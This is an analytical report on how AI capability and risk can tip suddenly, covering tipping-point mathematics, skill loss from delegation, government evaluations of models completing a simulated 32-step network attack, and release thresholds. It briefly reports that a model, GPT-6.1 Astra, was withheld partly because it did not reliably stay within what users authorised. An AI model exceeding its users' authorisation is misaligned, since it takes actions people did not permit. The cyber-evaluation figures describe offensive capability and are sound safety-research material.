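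This result depends on the square in z². Battu assumes that a workforce with few skills left gains less ability from each hour of exploration because it has also lost its mentors and routines. If the exponent were between 0 and 1 instead of 2, ability would recover smoothly. The result also depends on whether AI reduces or increases exploration. A system that suggests competing hypotheses and leaves people to judge them could increase it, which would raise the resting level of ability. Battu chose the numbers for illustration, so the model explains how such a trap could arise but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

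### Tipping by level, noise and speed

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish three ways a system can tip, of which a fold is only one. They produce all three in the same simple climate model, in which a colder planet has more ice and so reflects more sunlight. One is tipping by level, which happens if sunlight weakens by 0.04 per cent a year until the warm resting temperature meets an unstable one and disappears. Another is tipping by noise, in which sunlight stays constant but random variation can push the temperature past the unstable point.

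In the example where the speed of change causes the tipping, the relation between temperature and reflectivity shifts from one setting to another. A stable warm temperature exists throughout, but it moves during the shift. If the middle four-fifths of the shift takes about 24 years, the planet's temperature keeps up with the stable one. If it takes about 23 years, the planet's temperature falls too far behind and never returns to it.

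The mechanism resembles a forest whose climate zone is moving north. The trees could live at every place along the route, but they spread only so fast, and if the zone outruns them they die. Ashwin and colleagues capture this with a small change to the equation for the fold:

dx/dt = (x + p)² − m

At any fixed p, the stable point lies at −p − √m and the unstable one at −p + √m. Raising p moves both points without bringing them closer together, so no level of p is dangerous in itself. Now let p rise at a steady speed v, and let y = x + p. Then

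dy/dt = y² − (m − v)

This is the first equation again, with m − v in place of m. A resting state exists only while v is below m.

With m at 1 and v at 0.5, a system that starts at rest settles at a constant distance behind its moving resting point, and p can rise to any level without harm. With v at 1.25, the same system runs away after about 5.4 time units, when p has risen by only 6.7. Capping p at 10 would needlessly stop the slow rise and would not prevent the runaway.

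A system that has already been disturbed tolerates a lower speed. If y starts at 0.5 instead of −1, the limit falls from 1 to 0.75. Extrapolating from small disturbances also overestimates the limit. Near its resting point, the undisturbed system corrects a small displacement at a rate of 2 per time unit, and the edge is a distance of 2 away, which would imply a tolerable speed of 4. The true limit is a quarter of that because the pull back to the resting point weakens near the edge. An institution that copes well with minor surprises may therefore be much closer to its limit than people would infer from its record.

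Ashwin and colleagues also construct a system that has only one resting state, stable from every starting point, yet still tips when conditions change too fast. Such a system can eventually return to rest, but only after a large excursion, and a jump in risk could likewise do great harm even if it is reversible.

### Crossing a threshold briefly

Because a departure starts slowly, a system can pass a fold and still return if conditions improve soon enough. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, studied this in simple models of four parts of the climate. One is the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that they assume would eventually collapse if global warming stayed above 4 °C. In one scenario, warming peaks at 5 °C and takes about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C. The flow drops from 9 million cubic metres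 of water a second to 2 million and stays low. In another, warming peaks higher, at 6 °C, but settles within 1,150 years. The flow weakens but then recovers, because the peak passes before the collapse is complete.

The rule behind this comes from Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*. In the form that Ritchie and Clarke's group use, an overshoot is safe if

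χ < 16(τ/t)²

Here t is the time spent beyond the threshold, and τ is the time the system takes to recover from small disturbances at the level where conditions finally settle. The excess χ is the height of the peak above the threshold, divided by the distance from the threshold down to that final level. If τ is 10 years, χ can be as large as 1 when the system spends 40 years beyond the threshold, but must stay below a quarter when it spends 80 years there. The rule is accurate only near the fold, and in a system with random disturbances the probability of tipping rises gradually instead of changing at a sharp limit.

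Slow systems therefore leave more room for error than fast ones. In the climate models, the ice cap and the Atlantic circulation could survive centuries beyond their thresholds, but the Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon only decades or a few years. Similarly, a profession that loses its skills over a generation might survive a few years of excessive reliance on AI, whereas a computer network that fails within hours would leave almost no time to correct the problem.

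The point of no return also depends on how quickly anyone can reverse course. Ritchie and colleagues note that available technology may not be able to cool the planet as fast as their safest scenarios require. Most of their models have a single variable, and they treat each part of the climate separately. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a slow system tips and pushes a faster one toward its own threshold. If the coupling is weak, the fast system never reaches its threshold. With stronger coupling it crosses the threshold and comes back, and with even stronger coupling it tips too. An overshoot that is safe for one system may therefore not be safe for the systems that depend on it.

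People can draw opposite lessons from this work. Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) reports that Peter Cox, one of the paper's authors, took it to mean that slowing and reversing climate change is always worth trying. Another scientist, Lade, worried that readers would see permission to delay action for a century. His concern also applies to AI, because the rule helps only people who know where the threshold is and how fast the system responds.

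### Why recovery slows before a fold

The equation for the speed case also contains a warning sign. Near the stable point, a small disturbance shrinks at a rate of 2√(m − v), which falls to zero as v approaches m. Recovery therefore slows, an effect known as critical slowing down. If random shocks of constant size continue, each adds to the remains of earlier ones, so the fluctuations become larger and last longer. The table gives the values for m = 1, assuming small fluctuations.

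| Speed v | Recovery rate | Time to halve a disturbance | Correlation one time unit apart | Variance relative to v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 1.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 3.47 | 0.82 | 10.0 |

An observer doesn't need to know m, v or even the equation to use this. They only need to record the system regularly, subtract the trend, and check whether the variance and the correlation between successive readings are rising. However, most of the signal comes late. Halfway to the limit, the recovery rate has fallen by only 29 per cent. At a speed of 0.99 the signal is strong, but the unstable point is only 0.2 away from the stable one, compared with 2 at the start. In a noisy system, a chance shock may therefore cause tipping before anyone sees the strongest signal.

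The method also assumes that conditions change much more slowly than the system recovers, which Ashwin and colleagues stress need not be true. They add that noise alone can tip a system without any loss of stability, so there is no reason to expect its recovery to slow beforehand. Tipping caused by the speed of change gives the usual warning when that speed is steady, as in the equation above, but may not when it varies.

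### The record in ecology and climate

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) brought together work from several fields suggesting that the same signals might precede tipping in a wide class of systems, from ecosystems to financial markets. That work included *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008), which removed the trend from climate records, examined the correlation of the remaining fluctuations and found signs of an approaching fold. *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (Drake and Griffen, 2010) argued that slowing down should precede extinction when a worsening environment has brought a population to a tipping point.

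*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes the most direct test, an experiment on a whole lake. Over three years, ecologists gradually added top predators to destabilise the lake's food web and monitored an undisturbed lake next to it. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the change in its food web was complete. This is good evidence because the researchers caused the shift themselves and could compare the two lakes. They also knew in advance that a shift was likely and which lake to watch.

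Historical cases are weaker evidence because researchers who search the past for collapses and then look for warnings may find apparent warnings even where no threshold was near. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations that were not approaching any tipping point and selected the ones that had collapsed by chance. Variance and correlation often rose before these collapses too, because a population that happens to drift towards collapse produces this pattern on the way.

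Some false alarms come from the system itself. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always produce the signals but never tip. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, showed that the most common indicators can also fail to signal a coming collapse, even in fairly simple ecological models. Predicting whether a warning will appear requires detailed knowledge of the approaching bifurcation, which researchers often gain only after the collapse.

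Tests on real data have had similarly mixed results. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) state their conclusion about lakes in their title, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. In financial markets, *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* reports that variability rose before every known crash the study examined, but without the slowing down that a fold would produce. Variability also rose strongly on seven occasions when no crash followed. A regulator could still use rising variability as a warning if false alarms did little harm, but it doesn't show when a crash will happen.

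Attempts to calculate when a tipping point will occur have been less successful. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used the growing fluctuations in North Atlantic surface temperatures to estimate that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a range from 2025 to 2095. Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, applied the method to other temperature records and other indicators of the circulation and got dates from 2050 to 8065. Temperature records for this system cover about 150 years, which is far more data than anyone has for AI.

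### A critical AI capability for human skill

Writers on AI often use the language of tipping points without the mathematics. Kolt and colleagues, for example, compare the sudden appearance of new abilities in larger models to water freezing, but they do not specify a feedback or a resting state. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, go further and propose a critical level of AI capability beyond which human skill collapses.

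Their model has two variables between 0 and 1: human skill H and the share of work that people delegate to AI, D. Skill changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

People learn at rate α from the work they still do, and learn more easily if they already have some skill. They forget at rate β in proportion to what they delegate. Delegation grows when AI capability K exceeds human skill H, and it grows faster when other people are delegating too. As long as K is below 1, the model has two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. An unstable point separates them.

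The team simulated 100 people with random variation and raised K step by step. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, then fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. The critical capability is the value of K at which skill drops most steeply, about 0.85 in this simulation. It stayed between 0.82 and 0.92 when the team varied the other parameters.

This drop, near K = 0.85, is a form of tipping by noise, not a fold. In the equations without random variation, the full-skill state stays stable until K reaches 1, where it meets the unstable point and becomes unstable. In the simulation, chance pushes individuals across the boundary earlier, so the location of the drop depends on how the simulation represents chance as well as on human learning.

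The evidence concerns a different part of the model. In one study that Park and colleagues use, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower on later unaided exams than students without it. In another, specialists who had used AI for 12 weeks to find growths in the colon found 21 per cent fewer once they no longer had it. Park's team calculated a forgetting rate from each decline, but any single decline yields some rate, so this kind of fit cannot fail.

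The model also reproduces mathematics scores from the international PISA school tests in 15 countries (102 data points), though here the team used internet adoption in place of delegation to AI. It fits the seven average scores for OECD countries only slightly better than an ordinary logistic decline does. Because the scores fell gradually, they cannot show whether a sudden drop lies ahead. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the data support the decay rates, while the threshold follows from the form of the equations and remains a hypothesis.

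Applying the threshold also raises a problem. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing AI scores on four tests, such as the American bar exam, by the scores of human experts. On this measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 two years later. If the measure and the threshold were both right, society would have been in the danger zone for more than three years. The team calls these values upper bounds, because a good test score may overstate how well a system does real work.

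The claim that the loss is irreversible also needs qualifying, because skill recovers if people stop delegating altogether. D is then 0, and the 0.01 in the equation lets skill grow again even from nothing. Skill takes about 4.6/α time units to get back to half. Park and colleagues say that a society that had delegated for ten years would need centuries of practice without AI. In further simulations, raising the residual 0.01 to 0.25 cut the recovery time from 78 to 28 time units, which suggests that training programmes and written records could greatly speed recovery.

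In the simulation, when K is 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their work without AI raises average skill from 0.16 to 0.31. This is a 92 per cent increase, but it leaves skill below the 0.5 that the team treats as resilient. To reach 0.5, people must do 40 per cent of all work without AI. Regular practice is a sensible precaution even if there is no threshold, but the case for requiring so much of it depends on the part of the model that nobody has tested.

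### Rapid growth that stays bounded

*A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* (2026), a preprint without peer review, applies the fold to AI capability itself:

dX/dt = F − aX(1 − pX)(1 − qX)

X stands for capability and F for outside drivers such as investment, data and computing power. Multiplied out, the equation contains a drag on progress, a term in X² for self-amplifying growth and a term in X³ that limits it. If q is 0, the limiting term disappears, and once F passes the fold, growth starts slowly, accelerates and becomes infinite in finite time. If q is above 0, capability jumps and then levels off.

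In one of the preprint's examples, a is 0.4, p is 2/3 and q is 1/3. As F rises slowly, capability gradually increases to 0.63. At the fold, where F is about 0.115, capability jumps to a new resting point of 3.23, roughly five times higher. The equation also has strong hysteresis, because F would have to fall below −0.115 to bring capability back down. Withdrawing all investment would still leave capability at 3, so only something that pushed capability down could reverse the jump.

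The preprint concludes that infinite growth comes from the simplified equation, not from tipping in general. This agrees with Ord's doubts about infinite growth but is not independent evidence, because the modeller imposed the limit by choosing a term in X³. The preprint does not derive the equation from how AI development works or calibrate X to any measurement. The drag is also hard to interpret, because before the fold capability would fall back to zero if F did, yet developers do not lose their algorithms when investment stops.

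### Are AI records long enough?

Park and colleagues suggest watching measures of skill for slower recovery and rising variance. The table above gives an idea of how much data this would take. Between speeds of 0.75 and 0.99, the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.82. With 20 readings at each stage, the standard errors are about 0.21 and 0.13, so even this large rise is less than twice the combined error. PISA tests normally take place every three years, so collecting those 40 readings would take about 120 years.

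Records of AI capability have a more basic problem, since capability follows a rising trend rather than fluctuating around a resting value. One could instead study how long a laboratory's lead over its expected path lasts. In Burtsev's model, leads fade more slowly as R_AI approaches 1 from below, which is a kind of critical slowing down. But a laboratory that published four comparable results a year would need ten years to produce 40 readings. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every three months, it would double 40 times in those ten years. Conditions would change far too quickly for the method, and developers would have replaced both the models and the benchmarks many times.

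Warning signs are more likely to work in the systems around AI that have a resting state and produce frequent data, such as a company's daily backlog of unrepaired flaws or a hospital's error rate. But they also depend on what is measured. In the model by Park and colleagues, a shock to skill alone fades at a rate that does not depend on AI capability when people are near full skill, but a shock to delegation fades more and more slowly as K approaches 1. Someone who only timed how quickly staff regained a lost skill could therefore miss the approaching change, while someone who tracked how long people kept relying on AI after a temporary surge in its use might notice it.

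Routine output can hide the loss completely. Battu expects AI to raise performance on familiar tasks while the ability to handle new ones declines. An organisation could test for this by withdrawing AI from randomly chosen teams for a few days, giving them unfamiliar problems and timing how long they take to return to their earlier standard. By repeating the trial, it could measure recovery directly instead of inferring it from chance fluctuations. The other teams would serve as a comparison, as the second lake did.

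## How steady capability growth can produce a sudden rise in risk

Risk can also rise suddenly without a tipping point, even if capability grows steadily, because within a year an AI system can go from almost always failing at a harmful task to often succeeding. How much danger this creates depends on who can use the system and what obstacles they face, so a model of risk has to include these factors as well as capability.

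### Three factors that multiply

A simple model gives the rate of harm, h, as a product:

h = q × N × f

Here q is the chance that the system completes a harmful task once someone sets it to work, N is the number of attempts that people or AI agents make in a year, and f is the share of attempts that safeguards fail to stop. Suppose attackers use an AI system to make 200 attempts a year to break into company networks. Safeguards miss one attempt in 100, and the system succeeds in half of those they miss. The expected number of successful attacks is 200 × 0.01 × 0.5, or one a year.

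If each factor doubles, the rate of harm rises eightfold. The factors also tend to rise together, because a more capable system attracts more users and may be better at getting round safeguards. Two of them can change even when capability doesn't. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can take it back. Such a release raises both N and f, which is one reason to have release rules.

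In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) uses a related formula to argue that access matters more than ability. He scores a system's intelligence I, its usable knowledge K and its control over the world C from 0 to 1, and defines its impact as IKC + KC + C. If I is 1, K is 0.5 and C is 0.1, the impact is 0.2. Halving intelligence lowers this by an eighth, while halving control lowers it by half. This result follows from the form of the formula, so it isn't evidence about real systems. His simulations are a little more informative. In a purely digital setting, a highly intelligent agent made discoveries 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps required slow outside approval. He accepts that natural bottlenecks are weakest in digital settings, which is where attacks on computer networks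 take place.

### From a rate of harm to a probability

If harmful events occur independently at a rate of h a year, the chance of at least one within T years is

P = 1 − e^(−hT)

When an average of one attack a year is expected, the chance of at least one in a given year is 63 per cent, because some years have several attacks and others have none. When the expected number is 0.07 a year, the chance is 7 per cent in one year and about 30 per cent over five. The probability levels off as it approaches 100 per cent, but the expected number of attacks can keep rising. The probability is the better measure for a harm that society could not survive even once, while the expected number also matters for a harm that can recur, such as a costly break-in.

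The formula is misleading when failures are connected. Kolt and colleagues warn that many products now depend on the same few underlying models, so a single weakness can affect all of them. Suppose again that safeguards fail for one attempt in 100 on average. Each attempt might have its own 1 per cent chance of getting through, which gives the 63 per cent chance of at least one success calculated above, and rarely more than four successful attacks in a year. Or there might be a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody finds a flaw that disables the safeguards for everyone. Most years would pass without a successful attack, but a year in which somebody found the flaw would have about 100. Both cases average one successful attack a year, so a regulator who knew only the average failure rate couldn't tell them apart.

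### Tasks in which every step must succeed

Many harmful tasks consist of a long series of steps. If all n steps of a task must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is q = pⁿ. The table applies this formula to a 32-step task, assuming 200 attempts a year and safeguards that miss one in 100.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
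|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 0.39 | 32% |
| 0.98 | 52% | 1.05 | 65% |
| 0.99 | 72% | 1.45 | 77% |

Reliability per step rises by only a tenth from the first row to the last, while the chance of completing the task rises 21-fold. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that a system can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with a given chance of success s. For a 50% chance, this is about 7 steps at a reliability of 0.90 and 69 at 0.99. Progress on short tests may therefore seem to slow while the length of task that a system can complete still grows exponentially.

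Suppose the error rate per step starts at 10 per cent and halves every six months. The chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 3 per cent to 19 per cent after six months, 44 per cent after a year and 67 per cent after 18 months. A law proposed at the start that took 18 months to pass would come into force when the system succeeded about two times out of three.

If errors keep halving at a constant pace, making a task longer delays the rise in the chance of success but doesn't make it sharper. When the error rate ε is small, q is close to e^(−nε), so only the product of length and error rate matters. A task ten times as long follows almost the same curve, about 20 months later. How abrupt the rise is depends on the halving time. Going from a 10 to a 90 per cent chance of success takes about four and a half halvings, which is 27 months here. It would take 13 months if errors halved every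 three months, which is what the formula implies if the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every three months.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

AISI has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The tested models started with access to the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first results in April 2026, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported more in May. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), added others that summer.

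| Model | Results published | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Two strongest closed models (not named) | July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |

No model had completed the attack before April, but by the summer the best model succeeded in most attempts. The rise looks like the one in the calculation, but ten attempts per model are too few to show the shape of the curve. For example, a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The result for Mythos Preview also changed between two versions, so a regulator who tested only at each new product launch could miss a substantial gain.

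These completion rates do not show how reliable a model is at each step, because some steps are harder than others. A system with a reliability of 0.963 at every step would complete about three attempts in ten, and so would one with a reliability of 0.999 at 31 steps and 0.3 at the remaining one. Raising that step's reliability to 0.999 would increase the second system's success rate to 97 per cent. AISI's test provides some evidence of such obstacles. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first part of the attack and then stalled, though AISI could not tell whether it lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

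Steps are not independent either. Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple task, looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total, and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. This dependence makes long tasks harder than pⁿ implies. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this effect.

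Second chances raise the odds of completing a long task. If a system succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time and can retry once after a failure, its success rate per step rises to 99 per cent, provided the two tries are independent. Over 32 steps, this raises its chance of success from 3 to 72 per cent, with no improvement in the underlying skill. AISI notes that its network has no active defenders and imposes no penalty for setting off alarms. Attackers could therefore succeed much less often than the table suggests against a real company that locked out intruders after their first mistake, though a company that ignored its alarms could not count on that protection.

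### The dispute over sudden abilities

The mathematics of all-or-nothing tasks is also central to a dispute about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. On an arithmetic test, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then scores jumped at 13 billion parameters. On a test of word meaning in context, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that its design or training method was the cause, but a later, larger model, PaLM, scored above chance without a major change of design.

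*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring rule creates many of the apparent jumps in ability. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts only if all of them are right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then 0.95, the score rises from 3 to 33 and then 77 per cent. The average number of wrong digits falls in proportion to the gain in per-digit accuracy, from 2.5 to 1 and then 0.25. When the team rescored GPT-3's arithmetic in roughly this way, the jump disappeared. Small models had also appeared to score zero because the tests were too short to detect a success rate as low as one in a thousand. When the team set more questions, these models did better than chance.

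In a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of which gave no credit for nearly correct answers. The researchers who found this also made "abilities" appear suddenly in image-processing systems that were improving smoothly, by scoring them in a similar way. They did not claim that real jumps are impossible.

Wei and colleagues had already found this explanation incomplete, partly because sudden improvements also occur on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer's team removed the jumps on some of these tests by measuring how much probability a model gave to the right answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), however, used the same kind of measure on two large tests of this type and still found a threshold. Performance began to improve only once the model's prediction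 error in training had fallen below a certain level.

Later work supports both sides. In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025), 19 models scored almost nothing on a reasoning test until training computation reached a certain amount, and then scores rose sharply. A trend fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted how well the strongest would do at every intermediate step, but not at the last one, a simple division. The paper attributes the jump to errors that had accumulated over the steps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) supports the opposite view, reporting simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of a model's output. But the models were small, and the measures, such as word length and vocabulary, are weak evidence about dangerous abilities. A textbook account from October 2026, *Agentic Large Language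 Models*, still describes the suddenness as contested.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a third explanation. Training starts from random numbers, and models that differ only in those numbers can end up with or without a skill. As models get larger, the chance of learning the skill may rise smoothly, even though each model either learns it or doesn't. If the chance were 20 per cent and five companies each trained such a model, the chance that at least one model had the skill would be 67 per cent. Failing to find the skill in one model would be weak evidence that the others lacked it.

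If a harm occurs only when every step succeeds, an all-or-nothing score corresponds to the harm, and a jump in that score is a real jump in risk even if every underlying skill improved smoothly. For example, an attacker who needs control of a whole network gains nothing from a system that always fails at the last step, but a great deal from one that can complete it. So Schaeffer's argument, though sometimes taken as a reason to worry less about sudden dangers, doesn't rule them out for harms of this kind. A graded score is a better guide to the danger when harm comes in degrees, as when each slightly more convincing fraudulent message deceives a few more people.

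Some advance warning may still be possible. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous measures for forecasting, because these change while the all-or-nothing score is still near zero. An evaluator could track each step's reliability to predict when an attack will become feasible, and use the completion rate to judge how dangerous a model is now.

### A score that outran the general trend

Scores on a single test can rise very quickly while overall capability does not. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether AI systems can work out unfamiliar environments that people can solve. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 0.5 per cent for the models available at its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, according to the foundation's page on the model, and GPT-6 Astra reached 63 per cent on 3 September, according to *OpenAI's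 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The best score rose more than a hundredfold in about six months. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra scores 167 on it. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis puts the index's recent growth at 14 points a year, or about 7 points in six months.

The two scales are not directly comparable, but one would expect this contrast if each test has its own level of difficulty. A score stays near zero while a model is well below that level, climbs steeply as the model approaches it, and flattens near 100 per cent. Developers may also have worked specifically on this kind of problem, which would make the score exaggerate the general gain. The software around the model mattered too. GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with software that included features designed by OpenAI.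 A dangerous ability could likewise go from negligible to strong while the general index stayed on trend.

### Many dangers or one

An average of tests of different difficulty rises more smoothly than any single test, because only some of the tests are in their steep part at any time. Total risk also rises smoothly if different dangers become possible at different levels of capability, but it jumps if they all become possible at the same level. In a hypothetical case, there are 100 equally serious dangers, and capability grows from 0 by 2 points a month. If the dangers' thresholds are evenly spread between 0 and 100, two more dangers become possible each month, and all 100 are possible after 50 months. If every threshold is at 50, no danger is possible for the first 25 months, and then all 100 become possible at once.

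More generally, total risk rises at the rate of capability growth multiplied by the density of thresholds at the current capability level. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve centred on 50. The largest monthly increase is 4 per cent of the eventual total risk if the standard deviation is 20 points, and 38 per cent if it is 2. Halving the rate of capability growth would roughly halve these increases. Nobody knows how the thresholds are actually distributed.

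Harmful tasks would probably become feasible at somewhat different times, partly because they differ in length. A system has an even chance of completing a 10-step task when its error rate per step is 6.7 per cent, but for a 300-step task the rate must fall to 0.23 per cent. If errors halve every six months, the system reaches the second level 29 months after the first. Defences also vary, so poorly protected networks would become vulnerable long before well-protected ones.

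The smoothing fails if one danger is much worse than the rest. If one of 100 dangers accounts for 90 per cent of the possible harm, total risk jumps when it arrives, however widely the other 99 are spread. The smoothing also fails if many dangers depend on the same missing skill. An AI system that learned to carry out long plans without supervision might become more useful for network attacks, fraud and weapons research at about the same time. Dependence between the targets has a similar effect. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a power cut that brings down the internet, which then causes further power cuts. An attacker who could reach only the most weakly defended system in such a chain might still damage the others, so their higher thresholds would offer little protection.

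## Release rules and deployment thresholds

A new skill that enables many kinds of attack is most dangerous if everyone gains access to it on the same day. Developers decide when outsiders can use a new system, and the largest have written rules for that decision. Most of these rules set a deployment threshold, a measured capability level at which the developer must have certain safeguards before proceeding.

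Threshold models represent a release rule as a switch. The developer tests a system, compares the result with the threshold, and then releases the system, restricts its use or holds it back. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had nearly this form in 2025. It allowed the company to deploy a system if the system's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place.

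### How a hold turns smooth growth into a step

Suppose a company's best system gains 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the company releases its latest version every four months. Progress inside the company is smooth, but users see no change between releases and a 5-point rise at each one. The unreleased capability, which is the difference between what the company has built and what is in general use, climbs to 5 points before each release and then drops to zero.

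Now suppose users have a system at 160, the next one is ready at 165, and safeguards can handle only 161. The company holds the new system back until safeguards reach 165, which takes eight months at half a point a month. The system users get after the hold depends on what the company does during those months.

| Development during the hold | Best internal system after eight months | Rise for users if the company releases it |
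|---|---|---|
| Stops | 165 | 5 |
| Continues at the same pace | 175 | 15 |
| Runs at twice the pace | 185 | 25 |

If a new danger becomes possible every 5 points, a normal release adds one and a release at 175 adds three at once. The safeguards are ready only for the system at 165. If the company had to wait until they could handle its newest system, the hold would never end, because capability gains 1.25 points a month and safeguards gain only 0.5. The company can safely release the older system, but it still has 10 points of unreleased capability. A release rule therefore needs to specify which system can be released as well as when.

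In 2026 Anthropic at first withheld its Claude Mythos model because it was too good at finding dormant software bugs, then released a version several months later, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised.

A developer can choose a staged release, a middle option between a full release and a hold, which gives access to a small group first and adds users if nothing goes wrong. Suppose 500 people use a system for three months, and its safeguards have a weakness that one user in 1,000 discovers in a given month. There is a 78 per cent chance that at least one of them finds it. If only one user in 100,000 would discover it in a month, the chance falls to 1.5 per cent, but about ten people would find it in the first month after a release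 to a million users. A small trial is good at revealing common failures but can easily miss rare ones, and it helps only if the people who find a weakness report it.

### How far below the danger the threshold must be

A company tests only from time to time, and its tests are imprecise, so the threshold has to be below the level at which a system becomes dangerous. Let D be the dangerous level, T the threshold, g the rate of capability growth, Δ the time between tests and e the most by which a test can underestimate capability. A system that just passes may really be at T + e. By the next test, the company's systems have gained another gΔ. Capability stays at or below D only if

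T ≤ D − (gΔ + e)

With growth of 15 ECI points a year, a test every four months and an error of 2 points, the margin is 15 × 1/3 + 2, or 7 points. If the pace doubles, the margin has to be 12 points. A company that kept the 7-point margin could pass the dangerous level by 5 points before its next test. A company should therefore set g, the growth rate, to the fastest growth it thinks plausible before the next test, not the average of past years.

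The formula assumes that safeguards take effect immediately after a failed test. If they take two months, the margin must be 2.5 points larger at the slower pace and 5 points larger at the faster one. A general index is also an imperfect scale for this purpose, because a particular dangerous skill can improve much faster than the index.

One remedy is to test after a fixed gain in capability instead of after a fixed time. In 2024 Anthropic decided to run a comprehensive assessment whenever effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, had risen fourfold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, but would grow 81-fold in a year if the rate of progress doubled. A fourfold rise takes 7.6 months at the normal rate and 3.8 months at the doubled rate. Tests become more frequent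 as progress speeds up, so the margin can stay the same.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar adjustment, based on banking rules that can require banks to hold more capital during a credit boom. Requirements for testing, auditing and isolation would tighten when capability surged across the leading laboratories. Mehta bases these requirements mainly on recent trends, because a developer can game a single sharp threshold by staying just below it. But a rule based on trends reacts late to a jump, so he adds an immediate trigger for a system that crosses a declared level in a test of dangerous abilities.

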